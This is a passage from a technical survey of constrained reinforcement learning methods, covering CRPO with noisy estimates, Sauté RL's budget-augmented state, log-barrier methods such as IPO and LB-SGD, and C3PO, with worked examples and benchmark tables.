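Shrinking the band to zero during training removes this dependence. As the lower edge rises above 5, the run that stopped there resumes its reward steps and follows the edge up to 25. Gu and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated walker. With a shrinking band, cost converged to the limit. With a fixed band of 20 on either side, they say it converged to "the boundary", which could mean the limit or an edge of the band. They report a better balance of reward and cost than CRPO in every variant, although the tests enforced safety only after 640,000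 steps. A follow-up, *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024), uses the same three modes to reduce oscillation.

### Switching on noisy estimates

The two-speed example so far assumes exact cost estimates. If each estimate is an average over 30 episodes, its standard error is about 0.8. At true costs of 25 and 26, about a quarter of the choices between reward and cost updates are then wrong. With steps of 1 and η = 0.5, the cost mostly stays between 24 and 27, and more than a fifth of the policies in N₀ have a true cost of 26 or more.

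Longer training does not correct this. In *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026) analyzed switching when many devices train one model and only some report each round. With a fixed number of samples per round, their error bound for direct switching, which uses only the newest estimate, has a term that does not shrink with more rounds. CRPO's theorems avoid such a term by assuming increasingly accurate estimates, which for small problems requires the number of evaluation steps per update to grow roughly in proportion to T.

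Upadhyay and colleagues studied two ways of reusing old estimates. The first, momentum, keeps a running average that gives the new estimate weight α and the old average weight 1 − α. This reduces the noise but brings back some of the lag that CRPO was meant to remove. In the two-speed example with α = 0.1, steps of 1 and no noise, cost would climb to 32 before the average exceeded 25.5. The theory uses much smaller steps with momentum, which avoids such an overshoot. The second, STORM, removes the lag by evaluating the previous and current models on the same samples and shifting the old average by the difference.

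With either estimator, the bounds on both the objective and the violation shrink to zero roughly as K^(−1/4) for momentum and K^(−1/3) for STORM, where K is the number of rounds. The proofs require a convex constraint, so they don't apply to neural network policies in a CMDP. In a classification test where 6 of 20 devices reported one sample each, direct switching didn't meet the constraint within the run, but both alternatives did. In a fairness test, direct switching was too conservative instead, so noise can leave a model on either side of the limit.

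### Thresholds at or below the limit

*SPiDR* (2025), which runs CRPO with soft actor-critic, uses no tolerance and compares the estimated cost directly with d. If the estimates are exact, every policy that passes this check satisfies the constraint, but the agent's cost still rises to the limit.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and measures violations from d − ξ, a point ξ below the limit. It addresses robust CMDPs, in which the constraint must hold in the worst of a set of possible environments. Each update tries to reduce whichever is larger, the cost in excess of d − ξ or the shortfall in reward divided by a fixed number (50 in the paper's experiments).

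In the two-speed example the shortfall is 100 − x, so training settles where x − 25 + ξ equals (100 − x)/50. With ξ = 0, the cost settles at about 26.5, and 58% of episodes exceed the limit. Setting ξ = 5 lowers the threshold, which moves the settling point itself to about 21.6, and 17% of episodes exceed the limit. This reduces reward by about 5 units.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the returned policy does not violate the cost limit and earns a reward within ε of the best permitted policy's. But they assume that the best permitted policy has a cost of at most d − ξ, so the proof does not apply when the original limit binds. Without this assumption, they set ξ to zero, and the guarantee again allows a violation of up to ε.

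## Putting the remaining budget in the state: Sauté RL

PID control, augmented Lagrangians and CRPO all limit the average cost of an episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the cost of every episode to be at most d. One of its examples is landing an aircraft, where a 99% chance of a safe landing may not be enough.

Researchers call this an almost-sure constraint because it must hold with probability 1. It is stricter than the limit on average cost, which the best two-speed policy satisfies even though about 45% of its episodes have a total cost above 25.

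To keep every episode within the limit, an agent generally has to know how much cost it has already accumulated. Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") adds this information to the state and penalizes the agent for exceeding the limit. It has no multiplier, so it avoids the oscillation that dual ascent causes.

### The budget and the penalty

The new state variable z is the remaining budget. It starts at d, and after each step it changes to

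z ← (z − cost)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for cost. With γ = 1, z is simply d minus the cost so far. With γ below 1, later costs count for less, so dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the next step's costs. If γ is 0.99, a budget of 25 and a first cost of 1 leave 24/0.99, or about 24.2. Sootla and colleagues used γ = 1 for Sauté in all their experiments.

Costs are never negative, so z cannot recover once it falls below zero. An episode therefore stays within the limit exactly when z never becomes negative, and the algorithm can check this at every step. The reshaped reward is

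r̃ = r if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

The agent earns its ordinary reward while the budget lasts, and −n at every step after it overspends. (Sootla and colleagues minimize a task cost instead of maximizing reward, so their formula has +n.) Their formula checks z before each action, so an agent could overspend on the last step of a fixed-length episode without a penalty. The examples below therefore check z after the action.

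A wrapper around the environment makes these changes. It only gives the learning algorithm one more input and a different reward, so it works with most standard algorithms. Sootla and colleagues used it with PPO, TRPO, soft actor-critic and two methods that learn a model of the environment.

### Infinite and finite penalties

If n is infinite, a policy that maximizes the reshaped reward also solves the almost-surely constrained problem, provided that the expected total of that reward is finite. This is because any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite, so the policy never exceeds it, and the two problems have the same objective among policies that never exceed the budget.

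Training needs a finite n. For any finite n, Sootla and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that the Bellman equation holds and that the best policy needs only the current state and z as input. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it, and most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on it. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem, but the equation may not hold for that problem. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the almost-sure constraint as potentially "problematic for dynamic programming", the family of methods built on the Bellman equation.

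A finite penalty can also make a rare violation worthwhile. Suppose one step of an episode remains, and a fast action would earn 1 but break the budget with probability q. The fast action's expected payoff is (1 − q) − qn, and a slow action's is zero. With n = 50, the agent should act fast whenever q is below about 2%. Raising n to 1,000 lowers this threshold to about 0.1%, but no finite n lowers it to zero.

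### The two-speed example with a visible budget

In the two-speed example, z starts at 25 and falls by 1 with each fast step, so an agent that sees z can take 25 fast steps and then no more. No episode violates the limit, and the agent earns as much as the best policy under the average limit. The margin is still zero, because every episode costs exactly 25.

A margin appears when the next cost is uncertain. Suppose a fast step costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it still costs 1 on average. After 12 costly steps, the total is 24 and z is 1. Another fast step could bring the total to 26, so the agent must stop. The agent takes 24 fast steps on average to reach 12 costly ones, so its average reward is 24.

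The size of the margin depends on how large a single cost can be:

| Cost of a fast step | Average episode cost | Average reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 10 with probability 1/10, otherwise 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 with probability 1/30, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

In the last row the agent can never act fast, because one unlucky step would break the budget. The average limit would allow 25 fast steps per episode in every row. (A certain cost can also leave some budget unspent if it comes in large units. If every fast step cost exactly 2, the agent would stop at 24.)

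The almost-sure constraint also stops the agent from saving budget in one episode to use in another. Suppose again that every fast step has a cost of 1, but its reward is 2 in half of the episodes and 1 in the rest. Under the average limit, the best agent takes 50 fast steps in each high-reward episode and none in the others, for an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 50. An agent with a budget of 25 in every episode earns only 37.5 on average.

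### Tests on pendulums, a robot arm and Safety Gym

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each resulting agent for 100 episodes. They used four kinds of task:

- Pendulum swing-up: the agent swings a pole upright and incurs cost while the pole is in a zone around and to one side of the upright position. The budget is 30.
- Double pendulum: the agent balances two linked poles, and the first has a similar unsafe zone. The budget is 40.
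- Reacher: a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region. The budget is 10.
- Safety Gym: the Point or Car robot drives to a goal with a hazard nearby. The budget for Point is 20.

On the pendulum swing-up, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic kept every test episode within the budget. The Lagrangian versions and CPO each exceeded it in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability 1, but 500 episodes cannot establish this. If the episodes were independent, an agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% would have about an 8% chance of staying within the budget in all 500. The two model-based methods also became safe with Sauté but lost some reward.

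The double pendulum moves deterministically, but episode costs still varied widely under an average limit. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO prioritized reward from some starting positions and low cost from others. They satisfied the limit on average, but some of their episodes resembled those of unconstrained TRPO. TRPO with Sauté performed best overall. On Reacher, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were again safe on average but not in every episode.

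In Safety Gym, a few of the Sauté agents' episodes still exceeded the budget. Most episodes earned as much reward as those of TRPO-Lagrangian, but in a few the agent seemed to put avoiding cost ahead of the task, which lowered its average reward. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned more on average but regularly exceeded the budget.

Sootla and colleagues kept the hazard in a fixed place because some random layouts might have no safe solution. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the standard Safety Gym tasks, where the layout changes in every episode.

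### The role of each component

Without the penalty, the double pendulum agent behaved much like unconstrained TRPO. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid z, the agent used far less than its budget and earned much less reward, because it could not observe how much budget remained. The two-speed agent with a single probability p has the same problem. To keep its violation rate below 1%, it has to lower its average cost to about 16, whereas an agent that observes z can use all 25.

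On the pendulum swing-up, hiding z made little difference. Every episode started near the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by any given step.

The double pendulum results for different penalties, with a budget of 40, were:

| Penalty n | Average reward | Average cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
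| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

At least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget at every n, with an average margin of only about 2. Even n = 0 worked fairly well, since an agent that overspends still earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but values of 10,000 and above produced more. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary reward per step is between 0 and 1.

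The limit enters the problem only as the starting value of z, so a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from some outliers. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limit more reliably.

### PID and CVaR baselines

Sootla and colleagues also compared Sauté with a PID-controlled multiplier and with a limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes (here the worst 1%). These figures come from training episodes instead of separate tests. Each cell gives the mean, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of episode cost:

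| Method | Reacher | Point | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 18.2, 19.1, 19.4 | 16.2, 52, 55 | 19.9, 52, 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.4, 12.4, 14.9 | 19.2, 52, 55 | 16.7, 51, 64 |
| PID | 5.7, 10.0, 10.9 | 18.2, 52, 60 | 13.7, 48, 83 |
| CPO | 10.0, 11.7, 13.2 | 17.9, 52, 58 | 16.8, 53, 73 |
| CVaR | 7.8, 13.9, 17.4 | 0.9, 0, 33 | 1.0, 0, 39 |
| Sauté | 4.5, 8.8, 9.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 |

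PID made training steadier, but Sootla and colleagues found that its final results were much like TRPO-Lagrangian's, even after considerable tuning. They attribute this to the problem formulation, since both methods constrain only the average cost. On Reacher, PID lowered the highest episode costs, although none of the Lagrangian methods had converged there.

The Safety Gym columns are a weak test of PID because Sootla and colleagues set the budgets to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. The limit on average cost therefore hardly binds, and a multiplier has little to correct. The columns do show that an agent can meet the average limit and still far exceed it in some episodes. The PID agent's mean cost on Point was within the budget of 20, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more.

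The Sauté agent on Point left almost its whole budget unspent, probably because driving through the hazard costs about 50, which exceeds the budget of 20, so the agent has to go around. The detour reduced its reward only slightly, to an average of 2.77, compared with 2.96 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The CVaR method came close to Sauté on Point and Car, but about 1% of its episodes still cost at least 33 and 39, respectively. On Reacher, its mean cost of 7.8 was within the budget of 10, but at least a tenth of its episodes cost 13.9 or more.

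### Limits of the method

Sauté does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns to avoid overspending partly by overspending. Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that the almost-sure constraint can be too restrictive for some applications, where it makes the agent give up reward unnecessarily.

Each additional constraint needs its own budget variable, which enlarges the state and can slow learning. A Lagrangian method may need less data. Sootla and colleagues tested only one constraint at a time and expect that several would complicate the penalty. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds a separate budget to the state for each type of cost in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed, recorded dataset.

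### Scheduling the budget during training

In a follow-up, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, try to reduce training violations by starting with a small budget and raising it gradually. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually had a smaller burst of costs early in training. Their method, Simmer, has two versions:

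- PI Simmer starts from a schedule written in advance. A proportional-integral controller then raises the budget when observed costs are below the schedule and lowers it when they are above.
- Q Simmer learns by trial and error whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It earns the most for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when they are well below the budget.

On the pendulum swing-up with an almost-sure constraint, both versions reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the budget. PI Simmer did better, but it needs a reasonable starting schedule. An initial burst of violations remained, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment.

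They also added z to methods with an average limit. These methods don't always need z, since the two-speed policy p = 0.25 is already optimal without seeing it. But z can make learning easier, because the agent can see at every step how close it is to overspending. With default settings on the pendulum, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging without z, but almost never violated the average limit with it.

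On six Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues combined z with a PID-controlled multiplier and raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The table compares this with ordinary PID at a constant limit of 25. Training cost is the average per 1,000 steps, the length of one episode:

| Task | Final cost, Simmer | Final cost, PID | Training cost, Simmer | Training cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
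| PointButton1 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| PointPush1 | 25.9 | 23.6 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| CarPush1 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

Simmer reduced training cost by 22% to 30%. The four scheduled limits average 17.5, so on most tasks the agents probably stayed at each limit in turn. The final costs are again close to 25 on every task except CarPush1, and Simmer finished above the limit on three tasks, compared with one for PID. Scheduling an average limit therefore makes training safer but leaves the trained agent at the final limit. It also takes more data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

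### Multipliers and thresholds in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues put the multiplier in the state. It also records past costs, but it doesn't limit an episode's total cost. They prove that their agent satisfies its constraints with probability 1, where the constraints apply to the long-run average over an infinite run.

Suppose the two-speed agent runs forever with a limit of 0.25 per step, and λ starts at zero and changes by 0.01 × (cost − 0.25) after each step. The agent acts fast until λ passes 1, which takes 134 steps, so the first 100 steps cost a total of 100. Once λ has passed 1, the agent acts fast about a quarter of the time, and its average cost per step gradually falls toward 0.25.

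Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four areas. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Sootla and colleagues argue that an agent can track its accumulated cost directly, without a multiplier, and that the remaining budget z is the more intuitive measure of risk during an episode.

A policy can also take the cost limit itself as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train one agent for many limits. Its method, CCPO, constrains expected cost and keeps the limit constant throughout an episode. CCPO learns how the value of each action depends on the limit, computes the best distribution of actions for each of many limits, and trains the policy to imitate these distributions.

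Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the agents at 13 limits from 10 to 70. Across five tasks, the average excess over the limit was between 0.2 and 3.1 for CCPO. For two Lagrangian methods that simply received the limit as an extra input, it was between 2.8 and 23.7. Three training limits were apparently too few for those methods to learn how behavior should change with the limit. Sauté has an advantage here, because z can take many values within a single episode. (Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use the name CCPO for an unrelated method that has no budget in the state.)

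### Tasks that never end

A fixed budget does not suit a task that runs indefinitely, because the agent would eventually use it up. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026) adapts the idea to limits on long-run average cost. Its z starts at zero and adds the cost minus the allowance at each step, so a positive z means that the agent has exceeded its total allowance so far.

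An infinite penalty for any overspending would be too strict for an average limit. Yu and colleagues instead use the reward

r̃ = r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the value after the step. The function Φ is zero while z is negative, curves upward as a quadratic until z reaches a width W, and then continues as a straight line with slope Λ. The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier that depends on z. Over a whole run the differences cancel, so the total reshaped reward is the ordinary total minus Φ at the final z.

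The reward function on the extended state never changes during training. In primal-dual methods, each update of λ changes the reward and therefore the value of every state, which makes strong guarantees harder to prove. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total violation and the total shortfall in reward grow no faster than about √T over T steps. If a run is 100 times as long, the bound on violation per step is one tenth as large.

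For a two-speed agent that never stops, with an allowance of 0.25 per step and T = 10,000, the paper's settings give W = 100 and Λ = 8. The slope of Φ is then 0.08z, which reaches λ* = 1 at z = 12.5. Apart from learning errors, the agent's total cost therefore settles about 12.5 above its allowance of 2,500, which is 0.5% over the limit and leaves no margin.

In a small test problem, Yu and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times for 32,000 steps. It violated the limit less and lost less reward than a recent primal-dual method, while the violations of two other algorithms kept growing in proportion to time. The theory covers only problems small enough to list every state, and the algorithm requires as input how far below the limit some policy can stay. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the same guarantees can hold for larger problems where the agent must generalize between states.

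## Log barriers and interior-point policy optimization

Sauté RL replaces the limit on average cost with a stricter one. A log barrier keeps the average limit but adds a penalty that grows without bound as expected cost approaches it from below. The agent maximizes

J_R + log(d − J_C)/t

where log is the natural logarithm and t > 0 is a setting that the designer chooses. Optimization researchers call this an interior-point method, because the search stays inside the permitted region.

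*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) combines the barrier with PPO in an algorithm called interior-point policy optimization. The algorithm collects episodes with the current policy, estimates J_C, adds one log term per constraint to PPO's clipped objective, and improves the policy by gradient steps. The log term is a smooth approximation of the ideal penalty, which is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it. A larger t makes the approximation more accurate.

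### The margin formula

The derivative of the log term with respect to J_C is −1/(t(d − J_C)). The barrier therefore acts like a multiplier whose value depends on the current cost:

λ = 1/(t(d − J_C))

With t = 20 and a limit of 25, this implied multiplier is 0.01 at a cost of 20, 0.05 at 24 and 1 at 24.95. It depends on the current cost and not on past costs, so it avoids the lag that makes dual ascent oscillate.

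Rearranging the equation gives the margin at which training settles:

d − J_C = 1/(tλ)

At the log-barrier optimum, the multiplier λ equals the slope of the return–cost frontier, because the reward gained from a small increase in cost must balance the added penalty. The margin below the cost limit is positive for every finite barrier parameter t, whereas PID control and the standard augmented Lagrangian leave no margin.

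In the two-speed example λ is 1 at the resting point, so the margin is 1/t:

| t | Resting cost | Margin | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.99 | 0.01 | 45% |
| 20 | 24.95 | 0.05 | 44% |
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.17 | 19 | 6 | 5% |

The barrier keeps the agent off the limit, but designers usually choose a t that makes the distance tiny. Liu and colleagues illustrate the barrier with t = 20 and t = 50. In practice, they start with t equal to the largest total reward possible in an episode, which would be 100 in the two-speed example.

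The margin also depends on the task. Because λ grows with the reward scale, multiplying every reward by 10 shrinks the margin at t = 20 from 0.05 to 0.005. The margin is widest where the frontier is flat and λ is small, which is where staying below the limit sacrifices the least reward. This is sensible when the limit is an allowance, but less so when it marks the point where danger begins. A designer who needs a specific margin can set it more directly by lowering d.

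### The bound on lost reward

Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier costs the agent at most m/t in reward, where m is the number of constraints. For one constraint, let π_t be the policy that solves the barrier problem and λ its implied multiplier. Suppose π_t also maximizes the ordinary Lagrangian at that λ. Then

J_R(π*) ≤ J_R(π*) − λ(J_C(π*) − d) ≤ J_R(π_t) + λ(d − J_C(π_t)) = J_R(π_t) + 1/t

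The first step holds because the best permitted policy π* is within the limit, so the subtracted term is zero or negative. The second holds because π_t maximizes the Lagrangian. The last step substitutes the margin formula. Each further constraint adds another 1/t, which gives m/t for m constraints.

In the two-speed example, the agent loses exactly 1/t, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The loss is 0.05 at t = 20 and 6 at a margin of 6.

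The proof assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. It also assumes that a point where the Lagrangian's gradient is zero is a maximum, which is true for concave problems but not for neural network policies in general. The bound applies to PPO's clipped objective, which only approximates the true reward, and to the exact barrier solution rather than the policy that training produces.

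### The experiments of 2019

Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each:

- Point-Gather: a robot collects two apples among eight bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode.
- Point-Circle: a robot earns reward for running around a circle but has to stay inside a smaller safe region. The limit is 5.
- HalfCheetah-Safe: a two-legged robot earns reward for running but has a speed limit. The cost limit is 50.

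"IPO: Interior-point Policy Optimization under Constraints" compares IPO with CPO and with PDO, a Lagrangian method also implemented on top of PPO. IPO earned more reward than CPO and had a lower constraint cost, although CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO on Point-Gather, but its performance varied more during training. On HalfCheetah-Safe, PDO stayed within the cost limit but earned the least reward of the three.

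PDO's results depended heavily on the initial multiplier and its learning rate. IPO had only t to tune, and t had a predictable effect. A larger t increased both reward and cost, as the margin formula implies, but slowed convergence. A designer can therefore find a suitable t by binary search, although each trial value requires another training run.

In one test, Liu and colleagues raised the Point-Gather limit to 1. This hardly restricted the agent, since both IPO and CPO earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. An untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode. With training, CPO's cost rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. Extra bombs brought almost no extra reward, so even a weak barrier was enough to keep the agent well below the limit.

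IPO also satisfied two constraints at once in three versions of Point-Gather, and it tolerated moderate random noise in the robot's movements. Liu and colleagues report only averages over the ten runs, not the share of episodes that violated a constraint.

### When cost crosses the barrier

The logarithm is undefined once J_C reaches d. If an algorithm still applies the formula for the implied multiplier beyond the limit, the multiplier is negative and the agent is rewarded for incurring more cost. The method therefore needs a starting policy within the limit, and a randomly initialized network may not meet that condition.

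An agent that starts below the cost limit can still cross it later. In the two-speed example with t = 20, a step size of 1 and a starting cost of 20, the barrier hardly slows the agent at first. Cost reaches 24.9 after five updates, and the sixth takes it over the limit to about 25.4. Belouadah and colleagues note that a larger t makes the gradient steeper near the limit. The example settles only if the step size is below 2/t, which is 0.1 at t = 20.

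Noise causes the same problem. With a true cost of 24.95, almost half of all 30-episode estimates would be above 25. A margin of 6 would make such errors extremely rare. Smaller margins preserve more reward but are therefore harder to maintain.

A simple recovery rule, such as CRPO's, ignores reward and reduces cost until the policy is back within the limit. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) found this inefficient for robots with many constraints, because it corrects one violation at a time. They used IPO to train controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with more than ten constraints, including ones on joint speeds, slipping and contact between the body and the ground.

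Their rule raises the limit temporarily instead. At each update the working limit is

max(d, J_C + αd)

where α is a small positive number. With d = 25 and α = 0.2, a policy with a cost of 60 gets a working limit of 65. The barrier then pushes cost down, and the working limit follows until it reaches 25 again.

The rule can fail if α is too large. While the working limit is above d, it is always αd above the current cost, so the implied multiplier is fixed at 1/(tαd). In the two-speed example with t = 1/6, α = 0.2 gives a multiplier of 1.2. That is more than λ* = 1, so cost falls and eventually settles at 19. With α = 0.3 the multiplier is only 0.8, and cost rises instead. In general, αd has to be smaller than the margin that the barrier would produce. (Kim and colleagues rescale their reward and cost estimates, so these exact values do not carry over to their robots.)

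Kim and colleagues also replaced PPO with TRPO, which tests each proposed step and shortens it if necessary, so the algorithm can check the estimated constraints before it accepts a new policy. PPO was easier to implement but less stable. They wanted to spend less time tuning rewards, and they needed only three reward terms where earlier controllers often had ten or more. They did not aim for safe training, which they consider unimportant in a simulator. They tested the trained controllers both in simulation and on real robots.

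### Smoothed barriers

Another solution is to make the barrier finite everywhere. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a version that follows the logarithm until cost is 1/t² below the limit, then continues as a straight line with slope t. The agent can cross the limit, but the penalty keeps rising, which gives the agent a reason to return. Capping the penalty would remove that reason, because the penalty would be flat beyond the cap.

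The straight line also caps the implied multiplier at t. If t is below λ*, the penalty is too weak and cost exceeds the limit, so t must be at least λ* and the margin 1/(tλ*) can be at most 1/λ*². In the two-speed example this maximum is 1, so this barrier cannot hold the agent at 19 unless the designer also weights the whole penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, CSAC-LB, uses soft actor-critic and removes even this margin. They worried that a penalty below the limit would reduce reward, so they shifted the function to be exactly zero everywhere below the limit. At their setting of t = 2, the implied multiplier jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the limit, rises to 2 when cost is 0.75 above it, and then stays at 2.

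With this penalty, the two-speed agent would settle at an expected cost of 25.5, where the multiplier equals 1, and about 49% of episodes would exceed 25. Zhang and colleagues state that the penalty loses no reward relative to the constrained optimum, which holds in this example only because the agent ends up over the limit. The real algorithm applies the penalty to the estimated future cost of each action, so these figures are only a rough guide to its behavior.

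In the journal version of the paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the algorithm more cautious by training two cost estimators and using the higher estimate. This could lower the final cost again, by an amount that depends on how much the two estimators disagree.

The 2024 experiments included Safety Gym's PointGoal1 task, with five runs per method. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, learned the task but got worse later in training. Violations were rare in its data, so the multiplier fell almost to zero and the agent began to ignore the constraint. CSAC-LB has no multiplier that can decay this way, and it maintained its performance.

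In a second task, a simulated four-legged robot had to use as little energy as possible while staying within 20% of a target speed. Only CSAC-LB learned to do this at both target speeds, walking at 0.375 meters per second and galloping at 0.9. It was also the only method whose controller worked on the real robot without further training, although the robot accelerated less than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues credit the method's tendency to explore close to the limit, and they distinguish it from methods that aim for no violations during training.

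*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a penalty that starts when a constrained quantity reaches 70% of its limit and increases smoothly from there. Like a log barrier, it applies before the limit is reached, but the penalty and its gradient stay finite. It also does not need a temporary limit when training starts from a policy that violates the constraint.

### Safe exploration with adaptive steps

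An algorithm can take steps too short to cross the barrier instead of softening it. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with LB-SGD. Gradient methods are usually analyzed by assuming bounded slopes, but slopes are unbounded near a log barrier. LB-SGD therefore chooses a new step size at every update to keep the policy where the slope changes only moderately.

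Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, adapted the method to CMDPs and proved that, with high probability, every policy during training satisfies the constraints. For one constraint, the length of each step is at most

a/(√(Ma) + 2b)

where a is a deliberately low estimate of the current margin, b is a deliberately high estimate of how quickly the margin changes in the direction of the step, and M limits the curvature of cost. If these estimates are valid, a step of this length uses up at most half of the remaining margin. A second rule shortens steps further as the barrier gets steeper.

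In the two-speed example with exact estimates and t = 20, cost is linear in x, so M is zero and b is 1. Starting from 20, the agent may move at most 2.5, to 22.5, and then at most 1.25, to 23.75. The second rule determines the later steps, and cost approaches 24.95 without passing it.

The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- The designer already has a policy that is below every limit by a known amount.
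- From any policy close to a limit, some small change to the parameters moves it away at a minimum rate. Without this, the agent could come exponentially close to the limit.
- The policy keeps exploring. Standard softmax policies, which turn scores into action probabilities, violate this condition as they become nearly deterministic.
- The policy class is rich enough to represent good behavior. Any shortfall leaves an error in reward that more training does not remove.

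Under these assumptions, the margin never falls below c/t, where c is a constant. With one constraint, a discount factor of 0.99 and the paper's other constants set to 1, c is about 0.00001. The theorem therefore guarantees compliance but not a useful safety margin.

It also needs a lot of data. The algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring reward within about ε of the best permitted reward, apart from the error due to the policy class. Each update takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes, because the barrier's gradient is very sensitive to errors in a small margin, and the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε². Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a primal-dual method that needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over training, and they attribute the difference to the requirement of safe exploration.

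In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed within the limit without manual tuning. IPO and the regularized primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues also stayed within it, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned the methods' step sizes. LB-SGD found the best policy with less data than the primal-dual method, though it needed more samples per update near the limit.

"Safe exploration" in this theorem refers to expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

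### Central-path methods

The resting points of the barrier problem for all values of t form a curve called the central path. In the two-speed example, the costs along this path are 25 − 1/t, which approach 25 as t grows. Classical interior-point methods solve the problem for a small t, raise t and repeat, so they follow the path to the constrained optimum.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, aim to follow the same path without a schedule for t. They regard the barrier's margin as a bias that reduces reward. Their earlier method, C-TRPO, puts the barrier in the rule that limits how far the policy may change in one update, instead of in the objective. The rule forbids steps that would bring cost too close to the limit, but the allowed region moves with the policy, so the final policy can reach the limit. If the policy crosses the limit, C-TRPO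 takes steps that only reduce cost, as CRPO does.

Their newer method, C3PO, approximates this with PPO. It predicts how much an update would change expected cost and penalizes any increase beyond

w(d − J_C)

where w is 0.05 in the experiments. Each update may therefore use up 5% of the remaining margin without a penalty. In the two-speed example, an agent at 20 may first move to 20.25. Its margin then shrinks by 5% per update, to about 0.5 after 45 updates and 0.03 after 100. If cost is already over the limit, the method penalizes any update that does not remove the whole excess, so it needs no separate recovery rule.

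In theory C3PO therefore approaches the limit from below and ends with no margin. Milosevic and colleagues argue that this also improves reward, because an agent that reaches the limit too early can get stuck in a poor solution. They tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and five runs each. The final costs were as follows, with rewards in brackets:

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
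|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 15.0 (3,043) | 13.2 (3,019) | 28.9 (3,210) | 26.2 (3,205) |
| HalfCheetah | 13.3 (2,458) | 12.1 (2,841) | 23.2 (3,033) | 26.5 (3,036) |
| Humanoid | 1.2 (5,389) | 12.2 (5,746) | 12.7 (5,814) | 20.3 (5,877) |
| Hopper | 9.9 (1,674) | 17.7 (1,621) | 38.8 (240) | 18.6 (1,657) |
| CarButton | 53.4 (2.3) | 34.0 (1.1) | 39.2 (0.3) | 23.8 (−1.2) |
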